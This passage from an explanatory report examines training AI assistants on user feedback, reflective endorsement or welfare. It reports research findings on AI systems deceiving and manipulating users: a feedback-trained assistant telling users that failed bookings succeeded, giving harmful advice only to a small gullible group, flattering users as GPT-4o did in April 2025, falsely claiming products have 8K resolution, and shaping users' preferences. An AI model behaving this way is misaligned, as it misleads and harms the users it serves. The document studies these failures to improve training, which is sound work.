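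Users' own ratings may be more biased than those of paid raters. A thumbs-up always comes from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be stronger when the asker is also the rater, because she will tend to favour replies that match her own beliefs. A separate rater may not share her mistaken beliefs.

### Simulated users and targeted harm

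*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model trains on user feedback over several rounds. The researchers used language models to play the users, because exposing real people to harmful advice would have been unethical. In each round, an assistant based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback.

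The experiment covered four situations: therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, deciding whether to try something harmful, and political questions. The simulated users gave feedback that a harmful reply could exploit. In the therapy setting, for example, they liked support for things such as drug use. The starting model had safety training and behaved well in most cases, but within a few rounds of training it began to encourage harmful behaviour. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and would give better feedback if they believed it had worked. In political conversations, it came to agree strongly with even extreme views.

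Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers also mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Most gave sensible feedback, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful replies. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them.

The earlier formula shows why this would barely show in an average. Suppose errors are independent of value for 98% of users and have a correlation of -0.7 with it for the other 2%. If the assistant can tell the groups apart, training in effect selects replies for each group separately. With 16 replies to choose from, the majority gains 0.79 and the minority loses 0.48. The average gain across all users is 0.76, close to the majority's.

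Standard tests had the same weakness. After training, the assistant often scored no worse on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the differences from the original model disappeared. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the assistant to talk users out of travelling instead of lying about failed bookings. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so its stated intentions would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

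These results show that optimising for feedback can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in real products. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some users exploitable. They admit that the feedback in the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by 2026 standards. Still, the argument requires only that a small group of real users reward bad advice and that an assistant can recognise them from what they write.

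### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI added instructions to restrain it on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

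OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, which described the training in more detail, said the update had combined several changes, including the reward based on thumbs ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

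Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, and most of the results were good. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

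The A/B tests were poor protection because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users overrate agreeable replies, training on their ratings makes the assistant more agreeable, and this looks like an improvement in a test based on the same kind of rating. An independent check has to come from people or measures that don't share the error. The testers' doubts came closer to such a check, although a vague sense that something is off is hard to weigh against a positive result from users.

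Blaming the thumbs ratings alone would be too simple. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the new reward. It also said that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and user feedback helped convince the company, within two days of the full release, that the model was misbehaving. Users' reactions may therefore have helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. People may like one flattering answer but grow suspicious when every answer flatters them, or when they see the same praise in other people's conversations.

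### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after the rollback, and many people grew fond of it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style. The company finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

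Users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that they were upset partly because the newer model seemed cold by comparison. Some were still campaigning nearly eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). One supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that people could run the model themselves.

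This is evidence that the users' approval was more than a passing reaction. They had used GPT-4o for months, could compare it with its replacement, and asked for it back. Some had practical reasons for wanting it that a test for sycophancy would miss. A developer who attributed all of their approval to flattery would be assuming it knew their interests better than they did.

But we would expect people to miss an assistant that won them over by telling them what they want to hear. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. That users want to keep using it doesn't show that it was good for them, just as the traders with the largest losses in India were no less likely to keep trading than those with the largest gains. Settling the question would require comparing how users fared with GPT-4o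 and with another model, and the protests don't provide that comparison.

The group's small size doesn't settle the question either. After August 2025 only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the 0.1% understates its popularity among people who had the choice. Even 0.1% of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people, and Williams and colleagues' experiment showed that a small group can matter.

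There are two further reasons for caution. First, the model people fought to keep was not the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn after a few days. Second, users also complain about losing other models. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, the model's fans objected and called the replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Some of the attachment to GPT-4o may therefore have been ordinary dislike of losing a familiar tool.

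### What Meta gained by training on hearts

Controlled comparisons show more clearly how training on approval changes a model. Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant to earn more hearts, which they chose over thumbs because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning. They built a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

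The team trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the heart model received alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
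| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart model therefore increased hearts as intended, but from a low base. The 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful without becoming longer.

The side effects arose because people tend to give hearts as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training, the assistant said goodbye up to four times as often, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes did so repeatedly to people who weren't leaving. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, so the assistant might no longer ask the woman with the call options what the $2,000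 is for.

Han and colleagues say the gains came without a loss of helpfulness or safety, but their own figures show some loss of both. Helpfulness fell more clearly, by about 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. The full loss to users may be larger, because the helpfulness score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, which have errors of their own. The heart model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, so the team considered it useful mainly for tone.

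The experiment measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether the extra ones brought more people back. The original correlation between hearts and returning came from hearts people gave before the assistant was trained to earn them. People who like an assistant may both give hearts and return, so getting more hearts from them might not affect whether they return. An assistant that keeps ending conversations could even drive them away.

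### Why a later Meta team only ranked with thumbs

A second Meta team was more cautious. Nie and colleagues, who built the company's social chatbots, trained models to predict several user signals, including thumbs-up and whether someone continued the conversation. In a small study, both of these correlated highly with the team's main reward model, which it had trained on annotators' preferences. The researchers nevertheless decided that the signals were unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

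- **Delay.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. A model of their ratings therefore favours long answers over useful questions.
- **Endings.** People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the ratings reward flattery.
- **Different rates for different uses.** The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies widely between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply.
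- **Earlier turns.** The model gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

The first two match what happened with hearts, where training produced fewer questions and more goodbyes. The other two would matter less if users rated two replies to the same message instead of giving ordinary thumbs ratings, because the type of conversation and everything said earlier would be the same for both replies.

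A failed release also influenced the decision. When the team trained version 12 of its chatbot, a reward model scored the new replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with users, version 12 reduced the depth of engagement by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. The team concluded that it had trained the chatbot to write replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. It now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

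This happened even though the goal was engagement, which is much closer to approval than a user's welfare is. The team could see its mistake within a week because it could measure engagement directly. A developer who cares about welfare would have no such measure and might have taken the 70.7% as a success.

The team kept thumbs-up and continued use as additional scores for ranking replies. For each new version, candidate models write several replies to real users' messages, and the best-ranked replies become training examples. This limits the damage because the user signals help choose among existing replies, so the chatbot can't keep searching for new ways to raise its scores. But this is still best-of-n selection, so any errors in the signals influence which replies the next version imitates.

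Han and colleagues' method was also closer to ranking than the contrast suggests. At each of about 10,000 steps, their assistant wrote four replies, and the selected one helped to update the model. The heart model provided the reward for one of the three tasks. So the two teams differed mainly in how long and how hard they optimised for users' reactions. A signal that does little harm as one consideration in a single round of ranking may do much more harm after thousands of rounds, because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have shifted towards the signal's errors.

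## Using considered judgment as the target

Many approval errors occur because users rate a reply before they have thought it over or seen its consequences. A developer could instead aim for reflective endorsement, the approval people give after informed and calm consideration. The user would still judge her own affairs, but a reply would not be rewarded for flattery she would later see through or for matching a belief about the odds that she would later correct. However, developers rarely observe people in that state, so they have to infer what a user would approve of.

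### Desires about desires

When someone's desires conflict, we can ask which one she wants to act on. Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette, and may also have a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires, not to want one. Frankfurt was most interested in people's desires about which first-order desire should move them to act. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stop to prevail, so he takes the drug against his own will. The other doesn't care which of his desires prevails.

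A trader like those in Heimer and colleagues' brokerage records might set a loss limit of 10%, then move it to 20% when the price falls. If she hates doing this every time, a reply that just explains how to move the limit serves a desire to hold on that she disowns. There is no such conflict if she likes being someone who holds on. The original limit doesn't show which kind of trader she is, because it records only when she planned to sell, not how she feels about her later urge to hold.

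The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it isn't clear why it should have special authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question about it arises for her. But she can commit decisively to a mistake. A trader may wholeheartedly want to be fearless because she has read, wrongly, that fearless traders get rich.

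### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) deals with missing knowledge. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no errors in reasoning. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to choose clear fluids, so those are good for Lonnie.

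The trader's informed adviser would know how often such positions recover, what she needs the money for, and that she tends to move her limits. Because he is choosing for the trader as she is, he might want her to have a limit she can't move, or a much smaller position. A perfectly calm trader might do best with no fixed limit, since she could respond sensibly to each new price. Since active traders in these contracts lose money on average, the adviser might not want her to open the position at all. Frankfurt's test could rank her original plan above what she did, while Railton's could rule out both.

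Railton offered this as an account of what a person's good consists in, which ties considered judgment closely to welfare. In practice, though, nobody can consult their informed self, so an assistant or its developer has to guess what that self would advise and may attribute its own opinions to it.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Several philosophers doubt that the adviser's verdict is well defined. In 1988, David Velleman objected to a similar theory of Richard Brandt's, arguing that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they picture them. The trader could picture a 90% chance of losing money as a number, as nine disappointed people, or as one person celebrating. Each picture can be accurate and vivid, so if they would leave her wanting different things, there is no single answer to what she would want when fully informed.

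The best reply is to accept that some questions have no answer and to rely on judgments that stay the same under any fair presentation of the facts. If she rejects the trade after seeing the odds as a percentage, as a chart and through stories of both winners and losers, Velleman's point hardly affects her case.

David Sobel (1994) raised a different problem. To compare several possible lives, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, but having some experiences makes others impossible. Someone who has known luxury can't experience a simple life the way a person who has known nothing else does. Letting the adviser forget each life before trying the next doesn't solve this, because he must remember them all to compare them. Sobel added that an adviser who knew this much might find the actual person's life too limited to be worth living, much as some people now feel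 about life after severe brain damage.

Connie Rosati (1995) argued that acquiring all this knowledge would change the adviser's character and concerns, so the actual person might have no reason to defer to the adviser. A version of the trader who had vividly lived through a thousand bankruptcies might be too frightened to invest in anything, and that fear would be weak evidence about what the actual trader should do.

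Both objections are much weaker if the adviser needs only the information relevant to one decision. To judge the replies about the $2,000 of call options, the user needs time to think, and she needs to know how often such options expire worthless and what she would have to give up if hers did. She would still be recognisably the same person afterwards. People also ask assistants about decisions that can change what they care about, such as leaving a partner or having a child, and this defence works less well for those.

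### Whether there is a preference underneath

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned a more basic assumption. They argued that economists who try to correct people's mistakes often write as if a rational agent with consistent preferences were trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Their example was a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. He knows what both are and has made no error of reasoning, but he feels more like eating what he sees first. Correcting errors may therefore not reveal a settled preference.

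In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect psychological evidence that the way a question is asked can change people's preferences. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear its survival rate than if they hear the equivalent death rate, and their preferences can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference. If so, a calm questionnaire also helps to form the preferences it records, and the answers don't necessarily show what someone really wants.

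The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that correcting a mistake doesn't require a complete set of error-free preferences. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and buys a model only because an assistant wrongly told her it had 8K. We can tell that she made a mistake without knowing how she would rank every television. When no particular mistake explains a choice, as with the cake, the person's considered judgment may be as unsettled as their first reaction, and a developer has no hidden preference to recover. Considered judgment is therefore more useful for catching identifiable errors than for defining everything an assistant should aim for.

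### Rating a reply after its simulated consequences

The television example comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a way to train on better-informed ratings. The paper argues that someone rating advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort this prediction. Suppose a purchase is worth 1 to a shopper if it meets her needs and -1 if it doesn't. If an assistant persuades her that there is a 95% chance it will, its expected value seems to be 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90. If the true chance is 20%, its expected value is actually 0.20 - 0.80 = -0.60. Exaggeration raises the shopper's estimate, and therefore her rating, without changing the actual expected value.

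Their remedy is hindsight feedback, a rating that someone gives after learning, or being shown, what followed from a reply. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer them for the sake of training would be unethical, so the team simulated them. For each training conversation:

1. A simulated shopper with a particular requirement asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see their features.
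2. The shopper buys one of them or nothing.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, reveals whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The shopper compares two such experiences, and this preference trains the chatbot.

Ordinary RLHF would skip the third step. Llama-3.1-70B played both the shopper and the world model, and the chatbots were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, recommending restaurants and advising students on courses.

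They measured the result with a score called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored -1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. Training with hindsight raised both. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

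Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Participants shopped for an item that met an assigned requirement, chose which questions to ask, and received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the item.

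| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users gave the two chatbots almost identical ratings before the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. Yet users of the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing. Their immediate ratings also didn't correlate significantly with true utility, whereas ratings of the second chatbot did. The regret rate here is based on buyers' decisions to return an item. Those decisions are a good sign that the advice served them badly, although people can regret a purchase without blaming the assistant.

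The team assigned people to chatbots at random and the differences were large, so this is strong evidence that the method worked in this setting. But the setting suited the method unusually well. Participants could learn about the products only from the chatbot, while a real shopper could read the manufacturer's page. Whether a television has 8K resolution is also a simple fact that is easy to check. A language model supplied the feedback for training, so the study shows that people preferred the resulting chatbot in hindsight, but not that their own hindsight ratings would have trained it equally well.

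The chatbots trained only on shopping also changed slightly on other tasks. On one benchmark's tests for false or invented information, where higher scores are better, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50. Sycophancy scores moved by less than 0.02 in either direction, so the evidence of a broader improvement is weak.

### When a bad bet pays off

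Hindsight is less reliable when luck affects the outcome. Suppose an assistant recommends a bet with a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $200. The average result is:

0.6 × $100 - 0.4 × $200 = -$20

If people are pleased when they win and displeased when they lose, 60% of those who take the bet will approve of the advice afterwards. Those who take the other side gain $20 on average, but 60% of them will be displeased. Training on these hindsight ratings would therefore favour the assistant that recommends the side that loses money on average.

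Asking more people doesn't help. A million users who each took the bet once would give the developer a very precise estimate of 60%, but like a trader's win rate, that figure ignores the size of the gains and losses. A five-point scale might not help either. If winners gave 5 and losers gave 1, the average would be 3.4, which is above the midpoint. If people reported their gains and losses in dollars, the average would reveal the problem, but most advice has no such figure to report.

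Repetition gives each user a better view. After five such bets, three wins and two losses leave her $100 down, so she needs at least four wins to be ahead. The chance of that is:

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.337

About 34% of people are ahead after five bets, and about 9% after a hundred. More bets make the ratings more accurate only if users judge their total. If they rate each bet separately, 60% of the ratings will still be favourable. Even if they judge their total, the third who are ahead after five bad bets would have reason to think the advice was good.

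Hindsight ratings of risky advice need either repeated outcomes or odds that the rater knew in advance. People can't repeat many of the decisions that matter most, such as how to fund their retirement. For those decisions, raters need to know the odds and the amounts at stake beforehand, so that they can judge the decision as well as its result.

Simulating the same decision many times and showing the rater all the results can convey the odds. For the woman with the call options, the rater would see how often she loses her $2,000, how often she makes money and how much, instead of the result of a single lucky or unlucky earnings report.

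The simulation then has to be accurate. Liang and colleagues point out that if the world model isn't given the chatbot's reply, the chatbot can't get a better rating by distorting the world model's predictions. But the world model can still be wrong about the action the reply recommends. If it predicted a 75% chance of winning the bet, the average outcome would appear to be a $25 gain, and training would reward every reply that persuaded someone to bet. Users would lose money even though nobody had manipulated the prediction.

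### Asking real users again

Developers could also ask real users to rate a reply again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a chatbot's reply when they get it and again when something related happens. For example, someone might rate travel advice immediately, then get a second prompt when a booking confirmation arrives in her email. This prompt shows her the original conversation and asks whether she would now rate the advice differently. With her consent, the extension also shares the relevant part of her browsing history, which can show whether she checked the advice elsewhere.

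Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose three times. Relevance ratings changed most often, but in both directions.

In interviews, participants explained what had changed their minds. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, and a colleague then pointed out that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful but needed YouTube to understand it. Neither problem would have been obvious from reading the reply.

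Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the five measures tested were unrelated, at least one would look this strong by chance about one time in five, and the 71 ratings aren't independent because they came from eight people. The evidence is also limited because an email on the same topic doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. The study shows that asking people again is feasible and that they do revise their ratings, but it provides little evidence about how often first ratings are wrong.

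The repeated questions may also have changed the answers. One participant said that the surveys had made her more aware of how readily chatbots affirm people and more wary of their praise. That may have improved her judgment, but it means her later ratings reflected the surveys as well as the consequences. Kanwal and Tran describe a bias in the opposite direction. After choosing something, people often come to value it more and the rejected option less. A user who has followed an assistant's advice may therefore defend it later.

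### When the assistant shapes the judge

An assistant can influence someone's later judgment by changing what she cares about, without telling her anything false. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, who also worked on the simulated-user experiments, and four co-authors studied AIs that can change the preferences people use to judge them. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score every outcome. They extended it so that the reward function can change over time and in response to the AI.

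Suppose a user who likes saving and dislikes trading would score each month of saving at 3 and each month of trading at -5. If an assistant encourages her to trade for a month, she becomes an enthusiast and scores each later month of trading at 8. The assistant can either encourage her to trade all year or leave her to save.

| Preferences that supply the score | Encourage trading | Leave her to save |
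|---|---|---|
| Those she has in each month | 83 | 36 |
| Those she had at the start | -60 | 36 |
| Those she has at the end | 96 | 36 |

An assistant that maximises the user's approval month by month will turn her into a trader, because one month of low approval is followed by eleven months of high approval. Asking for her judgment only at the end of the year makes the incentive stronger. By then she could be calm, know exactly how much she has lost, and sincerely endorse what the assistant did, because the assistant helped produce the values she is judging by.

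Relying on her original preferences removes this incentive, but it would also penalize an assistant for helping her discover a love of music or get over a prejudice. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment when preferences change. They found that each either allowed some unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious, and concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

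Liang and colleagues' method doesn't address this problem, because their definition of utility assumes that the user's preferences are fixed. Simulated hindsight can keep an assistant from being rewarded for misleading a user about a television's resolution, but it wouldn't keep the assistant from being rewarded for teaching her to want a more expensive one. Kanwal and Tran propose making the change in people's values part of the target. Developers would ask whether people endorse how their values are developing, whether accurate information supports the change and whether the AI manipulated them. These are reasonable questions, but an assistant that can shape someone's values can also shape whether she endorses the change.

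Even an assistant designed to help people reflect can affect the conclusions they reach. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed a randomised trial in which some people thought about their careers with a GPT-4o chatbot and others completed the same programme as a written survey. Those who used the chatbot ended up more doubtful about their career plans and less committed to them. The survey asked for each decision once, whereas the chatbot asked again when someone hesitated. The people it pressed hardest ended up the most doubtful.

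Random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot caused the overall difference. The link with pressing is weaker evidence, because people who were already unsure would have hesitated more and been asked more questions as a result. More doubt isn't necessarily bad, since some career plans deserve it. But the two groups reflected on the same material and reached different judgments depending on who or what guided them. A developer who treated either group's final view as the users' considered judgment would partly be measuring the method of reflection.

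### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now tell their models to look beyond immediate approval. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its assistant to have, says that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It says that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills.

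The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Amanda Askell, its joint lead author, said in Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that people like others to look out for them without being paternalistic, and that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them. The constitution warns Claude that if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch hidden manipulation, but it might miss open, cheerful encouragement that slowly turned a saver into a trader.

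OpenAI published its revised Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

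*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage that comes closest to reflective endorsement. In it, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they didn't fully anticipate. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, it might point out that a user could regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

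This use of considered judgment is more cautious than Railton's theory might suggest, and it avoids some of the theory's problems. The assistant gives the user information and lets her reflect on it, so nobody needs to know what a perfectly informed version of her would want. On the options question, both companies' guidance seems to favour Reply B, which warns her but still answers. The harder case is a user who has heard the warning, asked the assistant not to repeat it and is about to spend next month's rent. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles already support the same answer, so the examples give little guidance when principles conflict.

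These documents are evidence only of how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

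A written aim has failed to prevent sycophancy before. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Harari found a similar gap on a smaller scale with the career chatbot, which was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently. Across the 17,930 conversation turns analyzed, it praised participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It did follow rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length, but it is much harder to check whether a reply serves what a user would endorse on reflection.

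## Using the user's welfare as the target

A developer could train an assistant to make users' lives go better, rather than to win their approval, either in the moment or on reflection. Flattery would then be rewarded only when it benefited the user. But the developer would have to decide what makes a life go well and how to measure it, and users could reasonably object to either decision.

### Three theories and a losing trader

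Suppose a retired man loves trading shares every morning, and it costs him $3,000 a year, which he can afford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three kinds of theory that philosophers use to decide whether such a habit is good for a person.

According to hedonism, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the $3,000 matters only because of the pleasures it would have bought and any worry its loss causes, so trading is good for the man if he enjoys it more than whatever he gives up. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked without their knowing they were in it. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. A trader who is happy only because he never adds up his losses is in a mild version of this position.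 A hedonist can reply that people who care about real achievements tend to enjoy life more, which would explain our distrust of the machine without justifying it.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their desires. If the man wants interesting mornings, he is getting them, but if he wants to beat the market, he is failing, however much fun he has. Derek Parfit showed that we can't just add up satisfied desires. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Someone with a free supply could satisfy this desire daily, but that hardly seems to improve her life. One solution is to give priority to what a person wants for her life as a whole. On this view, a trader who keeps satisfying an urge to win back his losses is worse off if he most wants to be out of debt.

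Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Trading might benefit the man by teaching him about companies, or harm him by keeping him from his friends. Critics call such lists elitist. Some philosophers answer that people benefit from the goods on the list only if they also enjoy or want them. Others add autonomy to the list, so that running one's own life is part of living well.

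The theories often lead to the same conclusion. The retired man's hobby is probably fine under all of them. If the woman with the call options loses next month's rent, she will be miserable and less secure, and she will have lost something she presumably wants more than a lucky trade. A developer can therefore recognise some bad advice without deciding which theory is correct. The conclusions differ more for a trader who enjoys himself because he wrongly thinks he is skilled, or a user who enjoys talking to an assistant that has convinced her of something false.

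### What a financial loss leaves out

The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) describes wealth as valuable only as a means to something else. How much a loss harms someone therefore depends on what the money would have done for her. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, for instance by using the natural logarithm of a person's wealth to represent its value to her. On that assumption, losing $2,000 harms someone with $3,000 about 110 times as much as someone with $200,000. The poorer person's welfare falls by ln(3,000/1,000), or 1.10 units, and the richer person's by ln(200,000/198,000), or 0.01.

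Like brokers' records, these figures leave out enjoyment, so a trading loss doesn't prove that someone's welfare fell. For some of the Indian derivatives traders with small losses, trading may have been a cheap hobby. This is harder to believe of those who lost more than ₹100,000. Most traders with known incomes had declared less than ₹500,000 a year, and a loss that large would be more than a fifth of their annual income.

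### Measuring welfare without asking for approval

Researchers can ask people how their lives are going instead of what they think of the assistant. In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Training on the answers doesn't directly reward an assistant for being likeable. But people get used to changes in their lives, so someone who lost her savings two years ago may report being almost as satisfied as before.

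The choice of questions also favours some theories of welfare over others. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that judging a life by the person's satisfaction with it amounts to judging it by how well it meets her desires for her life as a whole. A hedonist would ask about her moods instead.

It is also hard to know what caused a change in someone's answers because, as Denton and colleagues point out, people use AI alongside many other influences on their lives. Randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant solves this problem, but it takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in life satisfaction, a developer would need about 6,300 people in each group. If one version lowered satisfaction by half a standard deviation, but only for a vulnerable 2% of users, the average difference would be 0.01 standard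 deviations, and detecting it would take about 157,000 people in each group. Large developers have enough users for this, but they would learn only that one version was worse for people, not which of its replies had harmed them.

Health and financial records don't depend on what people say about themselves, but each covers only part of a life. An assistant trained to raise users' bank balances would advise against holidays. Luck affects these records, as it does hindsight ratings.

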